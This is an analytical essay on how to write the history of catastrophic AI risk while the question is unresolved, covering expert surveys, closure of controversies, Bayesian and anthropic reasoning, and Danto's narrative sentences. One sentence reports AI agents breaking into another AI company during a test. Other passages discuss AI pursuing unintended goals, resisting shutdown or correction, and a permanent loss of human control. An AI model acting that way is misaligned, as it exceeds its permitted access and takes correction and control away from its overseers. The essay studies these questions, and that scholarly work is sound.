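# Writing the history of AI risk while the central question remains unresolved

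## The disputed question about catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some people who build the most capable systems think the risk is large enough to justify slowing development. Other computer scientists consider it negligible or think nobody knows enough to estimate it. The dispute was unresolved at the end of 2026, although histories of the belief that AI poses such a risk had already begun to appear.

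The definition covers quite different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extinction, in the strict biological sense, means that no living human remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Civilisation could collapse without humans going extinct, and a permanent loss of control could leave everyone alive. Two people who speak of an "AI catastrophe" may therefore have different events in mind, so their estimates cannot simply be compared.

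### Five sub-claims

The belief is also a bundle. In its most common form it joins five sub-claims, that is, separate assertions that evidence can confirm or refute one at a time:

1. AI will exceed human ability in most fields.
2. Such AI may pursue goals that its makers did not intend.
3. People may be unable to correct it.
4. The harm could be catastrophic.
5. This could happen within a stated time, such as a decade or a century.

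The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the usual account of the link between ability and goals, in which people set an AI system a goal and the system takes dangerous or illegal steps to reach it. This doesn't require a machine that hates people. As people hand over more work to such systems and the systems become more able, a badly chosen step can do more damage and be harder to undo.

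Because the sub-claims form a chain, a person can find each of them more likely than not and still think the catastrophe improbable. If someone gives each of the five a 63 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10 per cent. However, some AI disasters would not require all five to hold. A group could use AI to make a biological weapon even if no machine had unintended goals, and many researchers fear that kind of misuse more.

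### Who accepts which sub-claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, accept the sub-claims about ability, goals, correction and harm. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from September 2026, Soares spoke of "literally everyone on the planet dying" and called this the most likely outcome. Their colleague Aaron Scher put the claim conditionally in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), saying that AI far smarter than all humans would go catastrophically wrong if people built it with current methods and understanding. The claim sets no date, and it would never be tested if people held off building such AI or found better methods first.

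Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, considers the same outcome much less likely. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, at 10 per cent. "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me," he told the BBC. He must therefore consider all five sub-claims possible, but he need not expect them all to come true.

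Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute several steps in the argument. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates the building of AI products from their adoption by a given person or firm and from their diffusion through society, and argues that diffusion is slow wherever safety is critical. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by their opponents at the AI Futures Project, attributes further claims to them, including that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that control is enough to contain the risk even without alignment (making a system's goals match what its makers intend). If this summary by opponents is fair, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the strong version of the sub-claim about ability, the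 sub-claim about correction, and any short timetable. They could still grant that AI may pursue unintended goals, since control is meant to deal with that problem. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* jointly with the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In it, the *AI 2027* team restated that they expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade.

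Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. His worry that a few people will have too much control over AI is nearly the opposite of MIRI's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of doom as below 0.01 per cent and Yudkowsky's as above 95 per cent. The list relies partly on Wikipedia and on PauseAI, a campaign group, and the paper acknowledges that the people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

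Other critics mainly object that talk of doomsday distracts from the more immediate effects of AI. The sceptics whom TVW described in November 2026 argue this, and add that such talk could produce rules that favour the largest companies. The complaint goes back at least to 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replied that surveillance, disinformation and military misuse deserved more effort than extinction. They granted superintelligence for the sake of argument, but wrote that AI depends on people for its energy, chips and networks, and would need fully automated mining, shipping and chip-making before it could do without them. Each step towards that automation would give people a chance to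 intervene. They likened the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, in which a possible infinite loss justifies action however small its probability.

That essay makes two separate arguments. The one about checkpoints bears on whether people could correct an AI and how much harm it could do. The one about distraction bears on priorities, and none of the five sub-claims settles it, because whether fear of extinction is well founded doesn't determine whether it crowds out work on surveillance. Richards and his co-authors said that extinction by a rogue AI "is not an impossibility", so it would be inaccurate for a history to class them as "people who thought it could not happen".

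### What the surveys measure

The longest-running survey of researchers comes from AI Impacts, which has polled the field four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. The general question asked how likely respondents thought it that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is the 2023 wording, as given in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent.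 For the previous round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who got that question.

The spread of the estimates matters more here than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 figures as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That conclusion is a little strong, since three quarters of the respondents gave a figure of 25 per cent or less. But the field has plainly not settled the matter when one expert in four says 1 per cent or lower and another one in four says 25 per cent or higher. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which publish less and less at the venues in question. Everyone also answered long before the summer of 2026, when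 OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company during a test.

Newer polls are smaller or ask about something else. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answer for two imagined worlds. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2 per cent. If by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the chance is 10 per cent. So the sub-claim about ability does a lot of work in these forecasts, and yet the median expert who grants it in full still thinks mass death unlikely. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters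 to bring in protective rules before the worst could happen. (The question leaves out a loss of control in which few people die, which the AI Impacts wording includes.)

Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. The largest group, 37.9 per cent, saw malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg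 put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and the rest said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

In the autumn of 2026, newspapers repeated one number more than any other: 10 per cent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. NDTV reports the same figure from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which consulted over 270 experts, but for a very different event.

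| Who gave about 10 per cent | Chance of what | Period and conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Portfolio |
| Median expert, forecasting panel | More than 10 per cent of people die within five years because of AI | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
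| MIT AI Risk Initiative's experts | Over a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion | Next five years, without more safeguards | NDTV |
| Geoffrey Hinton | All humans killed | Potentially within a decade | NDTV |
| Evan Hubinger ("greater than") | Human extinction | Within a decade | Los Angeles Times |

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10.0 per cent. The answers varied far less than those of human experts. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement probably reflects how often the figure appears in print.

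When AI will arrive is a separate question from whether it will be catastrophic, though press reports tend to conflate them. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers see an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Views of current AI were also muddled in the October poll. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent of respondents thought that human-level general AI already existed, and 52.4 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These answers concern ability and timing, not what goals such machines would have or whether anyone could correct them.

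### A critical review of the arguments

Opinion polls don't show whether the reasoning behind the opinions is any good. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined that reasoning in the peer-reviewed literature. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that touched on the subject only in passing, they had 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

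They found the literature fragmented and often speculative. Many papers define AI by comparison with humans, or assume that it will become conscious. Much of the argument depends on general AI, which "remains notoriously ill-defined". Many papers calculate probabilities, but the results differ wildly. One paper concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while another suggests that a certain type of system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Almost no paper discusses the chips, money, institutions or politics that any such future would depend on. One exception is the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical and economic bottlenecks would stop AI from improving itself at an ever faster rate.

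The complaint about missing material conditions is hard to dismiss, because the sub-claims about ability and timing depend directly on those conditions. But the review covers only part of the dispute. It deliberately excludes blogs, books and commentaries, which by its own account dominate the debate. Its search closed at the end of 2024, so it omits work from 2025 and 2026. The review also takes a side, calling for attention to move from the worst conceivable outcome to the way AI is embedded in society now, much as the distraction critics do. Because a paper can argue badly for a true claim, the review is better evidence about the state of the arguments than about the risk.

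Bareis and colleagues also hold that these futures "can neither be proven or disproven" and that one can only judge how plausible they are. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected on similar grounds, telling Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. The objection has more force against the claims taken together than against each one separately. People can test whether existing systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and a prediction of extinction by 2030 is false if people are still alive in 2031. But a forecast that gives extinction a 10 per cent chance is not refuted if people survive, because it gives survival a 90 per cent chance.

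### The historian's position

None of this amounts to closure, the point at which a community stops treating a question as open. Historians have written about many disputes that ended, and they have names for the mistakes that knowing the outcome can cause.

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told how the war ended judged that outcome more likely, given the facts they had read, than readers who were not told.

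Whig history presents the past as progress towards what the writer now believes. A Whig history of chemistry, for example, praises the alchemists for whatever resembles a modern experiment and treats everything else they did, including most of what they cared about, as delay.

A symmetric method explains true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley thought burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier thought they combined with oxygen. A historian using a symmetric method looks at the training, instruments and allies of both men, rather than attributing Lavoisier's view to the evidence and Priestley's to stubbornness.

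Hindsight bias and Whig history both require a writer who knows, or thinks she knows, how things turned out. Someone writing about AI risk in 2026 avoids both because she doesn't yet know who was right, which is what her readers will want to know. She also has trouble choosing neutral verbs. If she writes that Coxon "warned" of extinction, she hints that the danger was real, and if she writes that he "claimed" it, she hints that it was not.

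## When a controversy counts as closed

A controversy closes when the people involved stop treating its question as open. Martin and Richards, in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making* (1995), use "closure" for the process that ends a dispute. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), uses the word for the outcome and asks separately what led to it. His usage suits a historian better because disputes can end for different reasons.

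People can agree on a false answer and treat the question as closed. For much of the twentieth century, doctors agreed that stress and acid caused stomach ulcers, and few thought the matter needed more research. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused most ulcers.

Closure also differs from consensus, which is agreement on an answer. People can stop arguing without agreeing, because they are tired or have moved on to other things. A dispute can also continue even though experts broadly agree. David Harker calls a scientific controversy "created" when the public wrongly thinks such experts are divided, as when cigarette companies spent decades spreading doubt about the harm of smoking. The AI dispute isn't like that so far, because surveys show the experts far apart.

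### How disputes end

Engelhardt and Caplan's essay collection *Scientific Controversies* (1987) contains two lists of ways a controversy can end. The shorter list, by the philosopher of science Ernan McMullin, has three: resolution, closure and abandonment.

A controversy ends in resolution when evidence and argument bring the participants to agree. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. The American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory the next year and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark. The readings continued, although they should have been impossible without the prism, and most physicists soon lost interest in N-rays.

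McMullin uses "closure" more narrowly than other writers do, for cases in which something other than the merits ends the argument. In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko told Soviet biologists that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report attacking genetics. Geneticists recanted or lost their posts, and open debate stopped for years. (Elsewhere in these pages "closure" keeps its wider sense.)

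People can also abandon a controversy without being persuaded by good arguments or forced to stop. Followers of Leibniz and Descartes argued for decades over whether the "force" of a moving body was its mass times its speed or its mass times the square of its speed. They mostly gave up without either side winning, and physicists now use both quantities, the first as momentum and half the second as kinetic energy.

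Beauchamp lists five ways a controversy can close: sound argument, consensus, procedure, natural death and negotiation. Closure by sound argument is close to McMullin's resolution. Engelhardt and Caplan include a case study of Laetrile, a substance made from apricot stones that many American cancer patients took in the 1970s. A trial of 178 patients, published in 1982, found no useful effect. Some believers went on buying it, but this didn't weaken the argument against it. Closure by consensus requires only that enough people come to favour one side, as the doctors did with ulcers, whether or not their reasons are good.

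A controversy closes by procedure when a body with authority rules on it. The board of the American Psychiatric Association voted in December 1973 to stop classing homosexuality as a disorder, and 58 per cent of members voting in a ballot the following spring upheld the decision. Natural death is much like abandonment. In 1961 Americans seriously argued about whether a family with a fallout shelter could shoot neighbours who tried to get in. The argument ended without a winner when people stopped building shelters. Negotiation produces a settlement that both sides accept though neither thinks it correct, as when unions and employers agree on a limit for a chemical in factory air. Beauchamp concentrated on negotiation and tried to base a policy for settling moral disputes on it.

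It isn't always clear which kind of ending a dispute has had. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control cancer. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. Martin and Richards show how scholars of different schools would explain the end of the dispute. A positivist, who starts from the view that most scientists accept, says the trials refuted Pauling. A constructivist, who looks for social causes on both sides, says cancer specialists ended the dispute by denying him a platform and blocking further trials. Both accounts could be partly right. In 1993 the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a "compromise model" in which evidence and social pressure both help end scientific debates, though *Kitcher's Compromise* (1997) accepts the model only for episodes that meet its several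 conditions.

Part of the vitamin C question later reopened. The Mayo trials had given the vitamin by mouth, and in 2004 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health reported that injecting it into a vein produced far higher levels in the blood. This showed that the trials had left something untested, though not that Pauling was right about cancer. Such gaps are easy to miss once everyone considers a question closed.

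### Endings available to the AI dispute

The controversy over catastrophic AI risk could end in any of Beauchamp's five ways, but only a sound argument would establish whether the risk was real.

Closure by procedure is the easiest kind to imagine. A legislature could ban or license the building of AI that exceeds human ability, and companies would then know what they were allowed to do. The vote would decide how much risk to accept without settling how large the risk is. Two members could vote the same way even if one thought extinction nearly certain and the other thought it had a 1 per cent chance, which was still too high. Negotiation has the same limit, since companies and their critics could agree on safety tests without agreeing on what would happen if nobody ran them.

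Consensus could form in either direction. A bad accident might convince most people within weeks that the danger was real, though they might blame the wrong cause. Several quiet decades might convince them that it had been a scare. The controversy could also die a natural death as its main participants retired and their funders moved on. That seems a likely ending for a worry that never comes true, and a later historian could easily mistake it for a refutation.

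The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some disagreements run so deep that rational argument cannot resolve them. Richard Feldman replied that people can resolve them in the same way as everyday disagreements, but Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Feldman has a rather shallow idea of resolution. Some of the AI dispute may be deep in Fogelin's sense. People who disagree about whether an argument without precedents can justify a high probability may not change their minds when they hear another such argument. Events might change more minds, which raises the question of what each possible course of events would establish.

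### A catastrophe with or without survivors

A controversy closes when the community stops treating the question as open. If AI kills everyone, the belief that it would do so will have been true, but the controversy will never close, because no one will be left to close it or record the outcome.

A permanent loss of human control is less clear-cut, because people would still be alive to argue about it. If they had handed over decisions gradually, some would say that humanity had lost control and others that it had delegated sensibly. Even if they agreed that control had been lost, they could not observe that the loss was permanent.

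If a disaster instead killed a large part of humanity, surviving historians would have strong evidence that the danger was serious, but they would still need to establish the cause. If a group had used AI to make a biological weapon, the disaster would confirm the fear of misuse but provide little evidence about machines with unintended goals. Survivors would also disagree about whether the disaster could have killed everyone. The dispute about nuclear power continued after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Opponents saw the explosion as proof that they had been right, while supporters blamed a bad Soviet design and reckless operators. Estimates of the eventual deaths still range from thousands to tens of thousands.

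### A long safe period

Suppose a reader in 2026 considers two views equally likely. One gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe in some period and the other gives 1 per cent. In 1,000 imagined worlds, the 20 per cent view is correct in 500, and 400 of those get through the period safely. The 1 per cent view is correct in the other 500, and 495 of those get through. If she learns only that her own world got through, it is one of 895, and the 20 per cent view is correct in 400 of them. Her confidence in that view therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent.

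If the risk under the more worrying view had been 95 per cent, only 25 of its 500 worlds would have survived. Her belief in that view would have fallen from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe on the more worrying view | Belief in that view before the period | Belief after a safe period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 48 per cent |
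| 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |

Under the rival view, the probability of not surviving is 1 per cent in every row. The calculation uses Bayes's theorem, which multiplies the weight of each view by the probability of the observed outcome under that view. Survival has a probability of 0.80 under the 20 per cent view and 0.99 under its rival, so it is only weak evidence for the rival view.

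A safe period therefore counts heavily against confident predictions of doom but barely affects moderate warnings. The median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10 per cent, and a safe century would do little to show whether the researchers who gave that answer had been too worried. It also wouldn't bring together people who started far apart. Someone who began 90 per cent confident that the risk was 20 per cent would still be about 88 per cent confident afterwards.

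Repeated safe periods would be stronger evidence. If the 20 per cent risk applied separately to each decade, it would take 14 safe decades to bring belief in that view from 50 per cent to below 5 per cent. But few people think the risk works like that. Many expect one dangerous transition, after which humanity has either lost control or learned to keep it, and that would provide only one test.

The starting point of the test also matters. The test of MIRI's conditional warning begins when somebody builds the kind of AI it describes. If nobody does so before 2100, the decades without a catastrophe count only against people who expected that AI sooner.

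### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Some writers would object even to the small shift from 50 to 45 per cent. Nobody can find human extinction in their own past, so survivors were bound to observe that humanity had survived. According to the objection, they therefore learn nothing from observing it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes a related claim about natural disasters. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly from how often these events occurred in the past. But nobody could be around to observe a history in which such an event made observers impossible. These unobservable histories are the "shadow", and the paper concludes that, because of them, historical frequencies systematically understate the risks.

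In *Universes* (1989), the philosopher John Leslie had given a well-known reply to the more general objection. Fifty sharpshooters fire at a prisoner and all miss. If they had hit him, he wouldn't be there to wonder about it, but that doesn't explain why they missed. Fifty accidental misses would be an extraordinary coincidence, so he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher who works on the logic of evidence, initially disagreed. He argued that the prisoner must take into account that he could observe only his own survival. Given that, his survival is certain whether or not the marksmen meant to hit him, so it can't favour either explanation. A bystander, who would have been there whether the prisoner lived or died, may treat the survival as evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, but the prisoner may not. This is awkward, because the two could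 know the same facts about the shooting. Jonathan Weisberg objected in 2005 that Sober had treated the wrong information as background. In Weisberg's view, the prisoner should start from what he knew before the shots, when he didn't know he would survive. Sober later softened his position on the firing squad but continued to defend his argument about the physical constants of the universe, where no observer existed beforehand.

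People who live through the arrival of advanced AI will be in much the same position as the prisoner, because they are alive beforehand and can write down how likely survival is on each view.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) addresses the geological case. He imagines Jack, who lives after a long run of generations. Before each generation there was an unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life had a known chance, *q*, of surviving each eruption. Jack counts the past eruptions to estimate how often they happen.

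Thomas compares Jack with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when she sees heads, but during this run she stays quiet. If *q* is the probability that she stays quiet when she sees heads, and the coin landed heads *k* times, the probability of no barking is *q* multiplied by itself *k* times. This doesn't depend on the coin's bias, so once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the bias. Eruptions correspond to heads and fatal eruptions to barks. Jack should therefore rely on the frequency he observes, as Jacob does, provided the record is long enough.

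One difference between them is that Jacob would have been there even if the dog had barked. To address this difference, Thomas adds Jill, who studies Earth's eruptions from a Mars where nobody faces extinction. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, but Thomas argues that she and Jack should reach the same estimate.

Thomas accepts part of the case for a shadow. Given survival, the true rate of dangerous events is probably higher than the observed rate. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he finds that the two effects cancel out. This holds even when every eruption would be fatal. Jack is then certain to find none in the record, but he should still conclude that they are rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should conclude that heads is unlikely.

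*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* considers a different way of reasoning about observers, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which people reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Its Cold War example starts with even odds between a 99 per cent and a 10 per cent risk of extinction. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Someone who finds herself living afterwards should lower her belief in the 99 per cent risk from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. In every surviving world half the people live after the war, so this proportion cancels out and leaves the ordinary calculation.

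The objection is therefore not a good reason to ignore a safe period. Survival remains weak evidence against a moderate warning because, as the table shows, survival was likely even if the warning was correct.

### Safety after heavy precautions

The calculation changes again if people respond to the warning. Suppose that if the alarmed view is correct, the chance of catastrophe is 95 per cent without precautions but only 2 per cent with them, and that if its rival is correct, the chance is 1 per cent either way. Governments and companies take the precautions, and no catastrophe follows. Of 500 worlds where the alarmed view is correct, 490 avoid catastrophe, compared with 495 of 500 where its rival is correct. Belief in the alarmed view stays at almost exactly 50 per cent, although the same safe period without precautions would have cut it to about 5 per cent.

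People still argue about the year 2000 computer bug. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before January 2000. When little went wrong, some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that there had never been much danger. Sceptics could point to countries that spent little and also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed.

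The ozone layer is a better case for showing that people averted a danger. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in 1974 how chlorine from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the chemicals two years later. Scientists had therefore measured the mechanism and observed the damage before the main precautions took effect. Paul Newman and colleagues could then simulate a world without the limits, and in 2009 they reported that about two thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

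Historians of AI would need the same kind of evidence. They could look for dangerous behaviour in sealed tests of systems without safeguards, or for accidents that safeguards stopped partway. Comparing cautious countries with careless ones would help less than it does in medicine, because one uncontrolled system might harm both. If the main precaution was to avoid building the most capable systems, there would be nothing to test. A historian could explain why people had thought the precaution necessary, but might never find out whether it was.

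### Sub-claims that could close separately

A demonstration could close the sub-claim about ability. If machines did the whole work of most occupations without human help, and did it better and more cheaply than people, few would still deny it. But people would need to agree on the test in advance, since the researchers in the Cybernews poll disagreed about whether human-level AI already existed. Disproving the sub-claim would be harder, because a machine that can't do something this year may do it later.

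The weak version of the sub-claim about goals is only that AI may pursue aims its makers did not intend. A few well-documented cases that other researchers can reproduce and that have no simpler explanation would confirm it. The stronger version, that a highly capable system keeps such aims through training and pursues them over long periods, would require much more evidence. Evidence against it would include reliable ways to find out what a system is aiming at. Researchers could test these methods by planting a hidden goal in a system and asking colleagues who don't know about it to find it.

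Researchers can also partly test whether people can correct such AI. They can give a system a reason to resist being shut down or retrained, then try to shut it down and retrain it. If they kept failing under realistic conditions, that would be strong evidence that correction is difficult. Success would be less decisive because a more capable system might behave differently, so researchers would have to repeat the tests as systems became more capable.

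The sub-claim about catastrophic harm is unlikely to close completely unless the harm occurs, but some of the steps towards it are observable. Richards and colleagues pointed to a dependence on people, which investigators can check by seeing whether factories and mines still need human workers. That would settle the question for one route to extinction but not for others, such as an engineered disease.

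Claims about timing are the simplest to test, because a flat prediction fails if its date passes without the event. Forecasters who give probabilities instead can assign them to many smaller events along the way, building a record that others can score.

Closing one sub-claim could remove one route to catastrophe without settling the whole question. If researchers found a dependable way to correct any AI system, most of the argument that people could accidentally lose control of AI would no longer hold, but someone could still use a perfectly obedient system to design a weapon.

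## Descriptions of the past that depend on the ending

Historians often describe an event by mentioning something that happened later. Nobody in 1618 could have written "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", because nobody knew the fighting would last until 1648. The American philosopher Arthur Danto used this example in his article "Narrative Sentences" (1962) and his book *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). His argument explains why a historian in 2026 can't yet say some of the most natural things about the people who first worried about AI.

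### Danto's Ideal Chronicler

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything as it happens, including people's thoughts, and immediately writes it down. In May 1618 the Chronicler would have recorded that Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic officials and their secretary out of a castle window, and that all three survived. The Chronicler could not have recorded that a thirty-year war had begun. The record would be accurate but would leave out the main reason historians care about that day. Likewise, the Chronicler could not have recorded Isaac Newton's birth as the birth of a famous scientist.

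Danto called the missing sentences "narrative sentences". They refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. Van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), revisits Danto's example of Jones planting a rose. A neighbour can see that Jones is planting a rose, but she can't see that he is planting a prize-winning rose, because the competition hasn't taken place yet. Phrases such as "anticipated", "gave rise to" and "correctly predicted" usually mark a narrative sentence.

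The description "correctly predicted" matters most for AI risk. In 1965 a reader might have predicted that Danto's book would become a classic, based on the enthusiasm of its first readers. Saying in 1985 that she had predicted correctly required different evidence, such as the new edition of that year. However good someone's reasons for a prediction are, the evidence that it came true doesn't exist when she makes it.

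Danto concluded that nobody can describe an event completely, because a complete description would place the event in every story to which it belongs, and some of those stories aren't over. But according to *Danto's Dialectic*, he wanted to show that the conditions sceptics regard as barriers to historical knowledge are what make it possible. Because she came later, a modern historian knows things about 1618 that no one alive then could have known. A historian of AI risk is more like someone writing about the Thirty Years War in 1630, who could say a good deal about its causes but couldn't have known to call it that.

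*What did Danto show?* accepts this logic but denies that it sets history apart from science. When part of an animal population splits off, biologists can't tell whether a new species has begun until many generations later. The paper also points out that an event's significance can stay hidden because nobody has the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours closely examining the rocks in a Welsh valley for fossils, but failed to notice the scratches and stranded boulders that a glacier had left. No later event had to happen before somebody could recognise this evidence.

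Both problems affect histories of AI risk. "He foresaw a catastrophe" can be true only if a catastrophe happens, and none has yet. Saying that someone writing in the 1960s "described the alignment problem" requires only a concept that came later. Some of the open questions, such as whether existing AI systems already have goals that their makers didn't intend, are more like the Welsh valley than the animal population.

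According to the paper, all this has little practical importance because everybody already knows that an unfinished event can't have a confirmed explanation. Even if everybody does know this, writers on AI risk still choose words that assume an ending.

### Historians who write before the end

One reply is that every historian writes too early, because later historians revise everything. *The present as history* (Hobsbawm, 1993), a lecture on writing the history of one's own time, repeats the saying that all history is contemporary history in fancy dress. Theodor Mommsen wrote about Rome as a German liberal of the generation of 1848, and Hobsbawm saw Bismarck behind Mommsen's Julius Caesar and the fascist dictators behind Ronald Syme's. Both scholars knew how Caesar's life had ended, but they described him differently because they had lived through different things.

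Hobsbawm also had an example from his own work. The Soviet Union collapsed while he was planning a history of the twentieth century, and he argued that any history of the century written afterwards had to differ from those written before. His book, *Age of Extremes* (1994), covers a "short twentieth century" from 1914 to 1991. Ascherson, in *The age of Hobsbawm*, remarked that Hobsbawm had invented a new period to fit his book. Nobody could have used that period in 1985, because it ends with the Soviet collapse. After the collapse, historians could no longer describe the Russian Revolution of 1917 as the start of something that might outlast capitalism, because what it started had ended after 74 years.

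The ending also went against Hobsbawm's hopes. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* noted that the ideals and institutions Hobsbawm had been committed to for most of his life had apparently collapsed, and thought this helped make the century look like a dark tale of error. Therborn, in *The Autobiography of the Twentieth Century*, was sure that the next century's historians would see things differently and others would revise their accounts in turn.

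The reply shows that an unknown ending is no reason to stop writing. A careful 1980 book about how Soviet ministries planned steel production can still be useful. But the comparison with AI risk is loose, because Hobsbawm was writing about a state and its consequences, while a history of AI risk is about a prediction. A closer comparison would be a history, written in 1985, of the belief that the Soviet Union would collapse.

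That history would have had to cover Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident whose essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* appeared in the West in 1970. He expected a war with China to break the country apart. In 1985 a historian could reasonably have called the essay a failed prediction. After 1991 the same essay looked perceptive, although Amalrik had the date wrong and the war never came. A historian who had called him a crank would then have had to rewrite the account, while one who had reported what he predicted, when and why would have had little to correct.

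### Words that need an ending

A historian can use narrative sentences whenever the later event has already happened. For now, she has to avoid only those that depend on the answer to the disputed question. The examples below concern I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote about very intelligent machines in 1965, and Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist who wrote about them in 1993.

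| Sentence | What has to happen later to make it true | Usable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Good argued that an intelligent enough machine could design a better one | Nothing | Yes |
| Good's argument influenced Vinge | Vinge draws on it in 1993 | Yes |
| Good was a precursor of AI safety research | People take up such research | Yes |
| Good foresaw the danger of AI | AI proves dangerous in roughly the way he described | No |
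| The fears of 2026 were a false alarm | The danger proves never to have existed | No |
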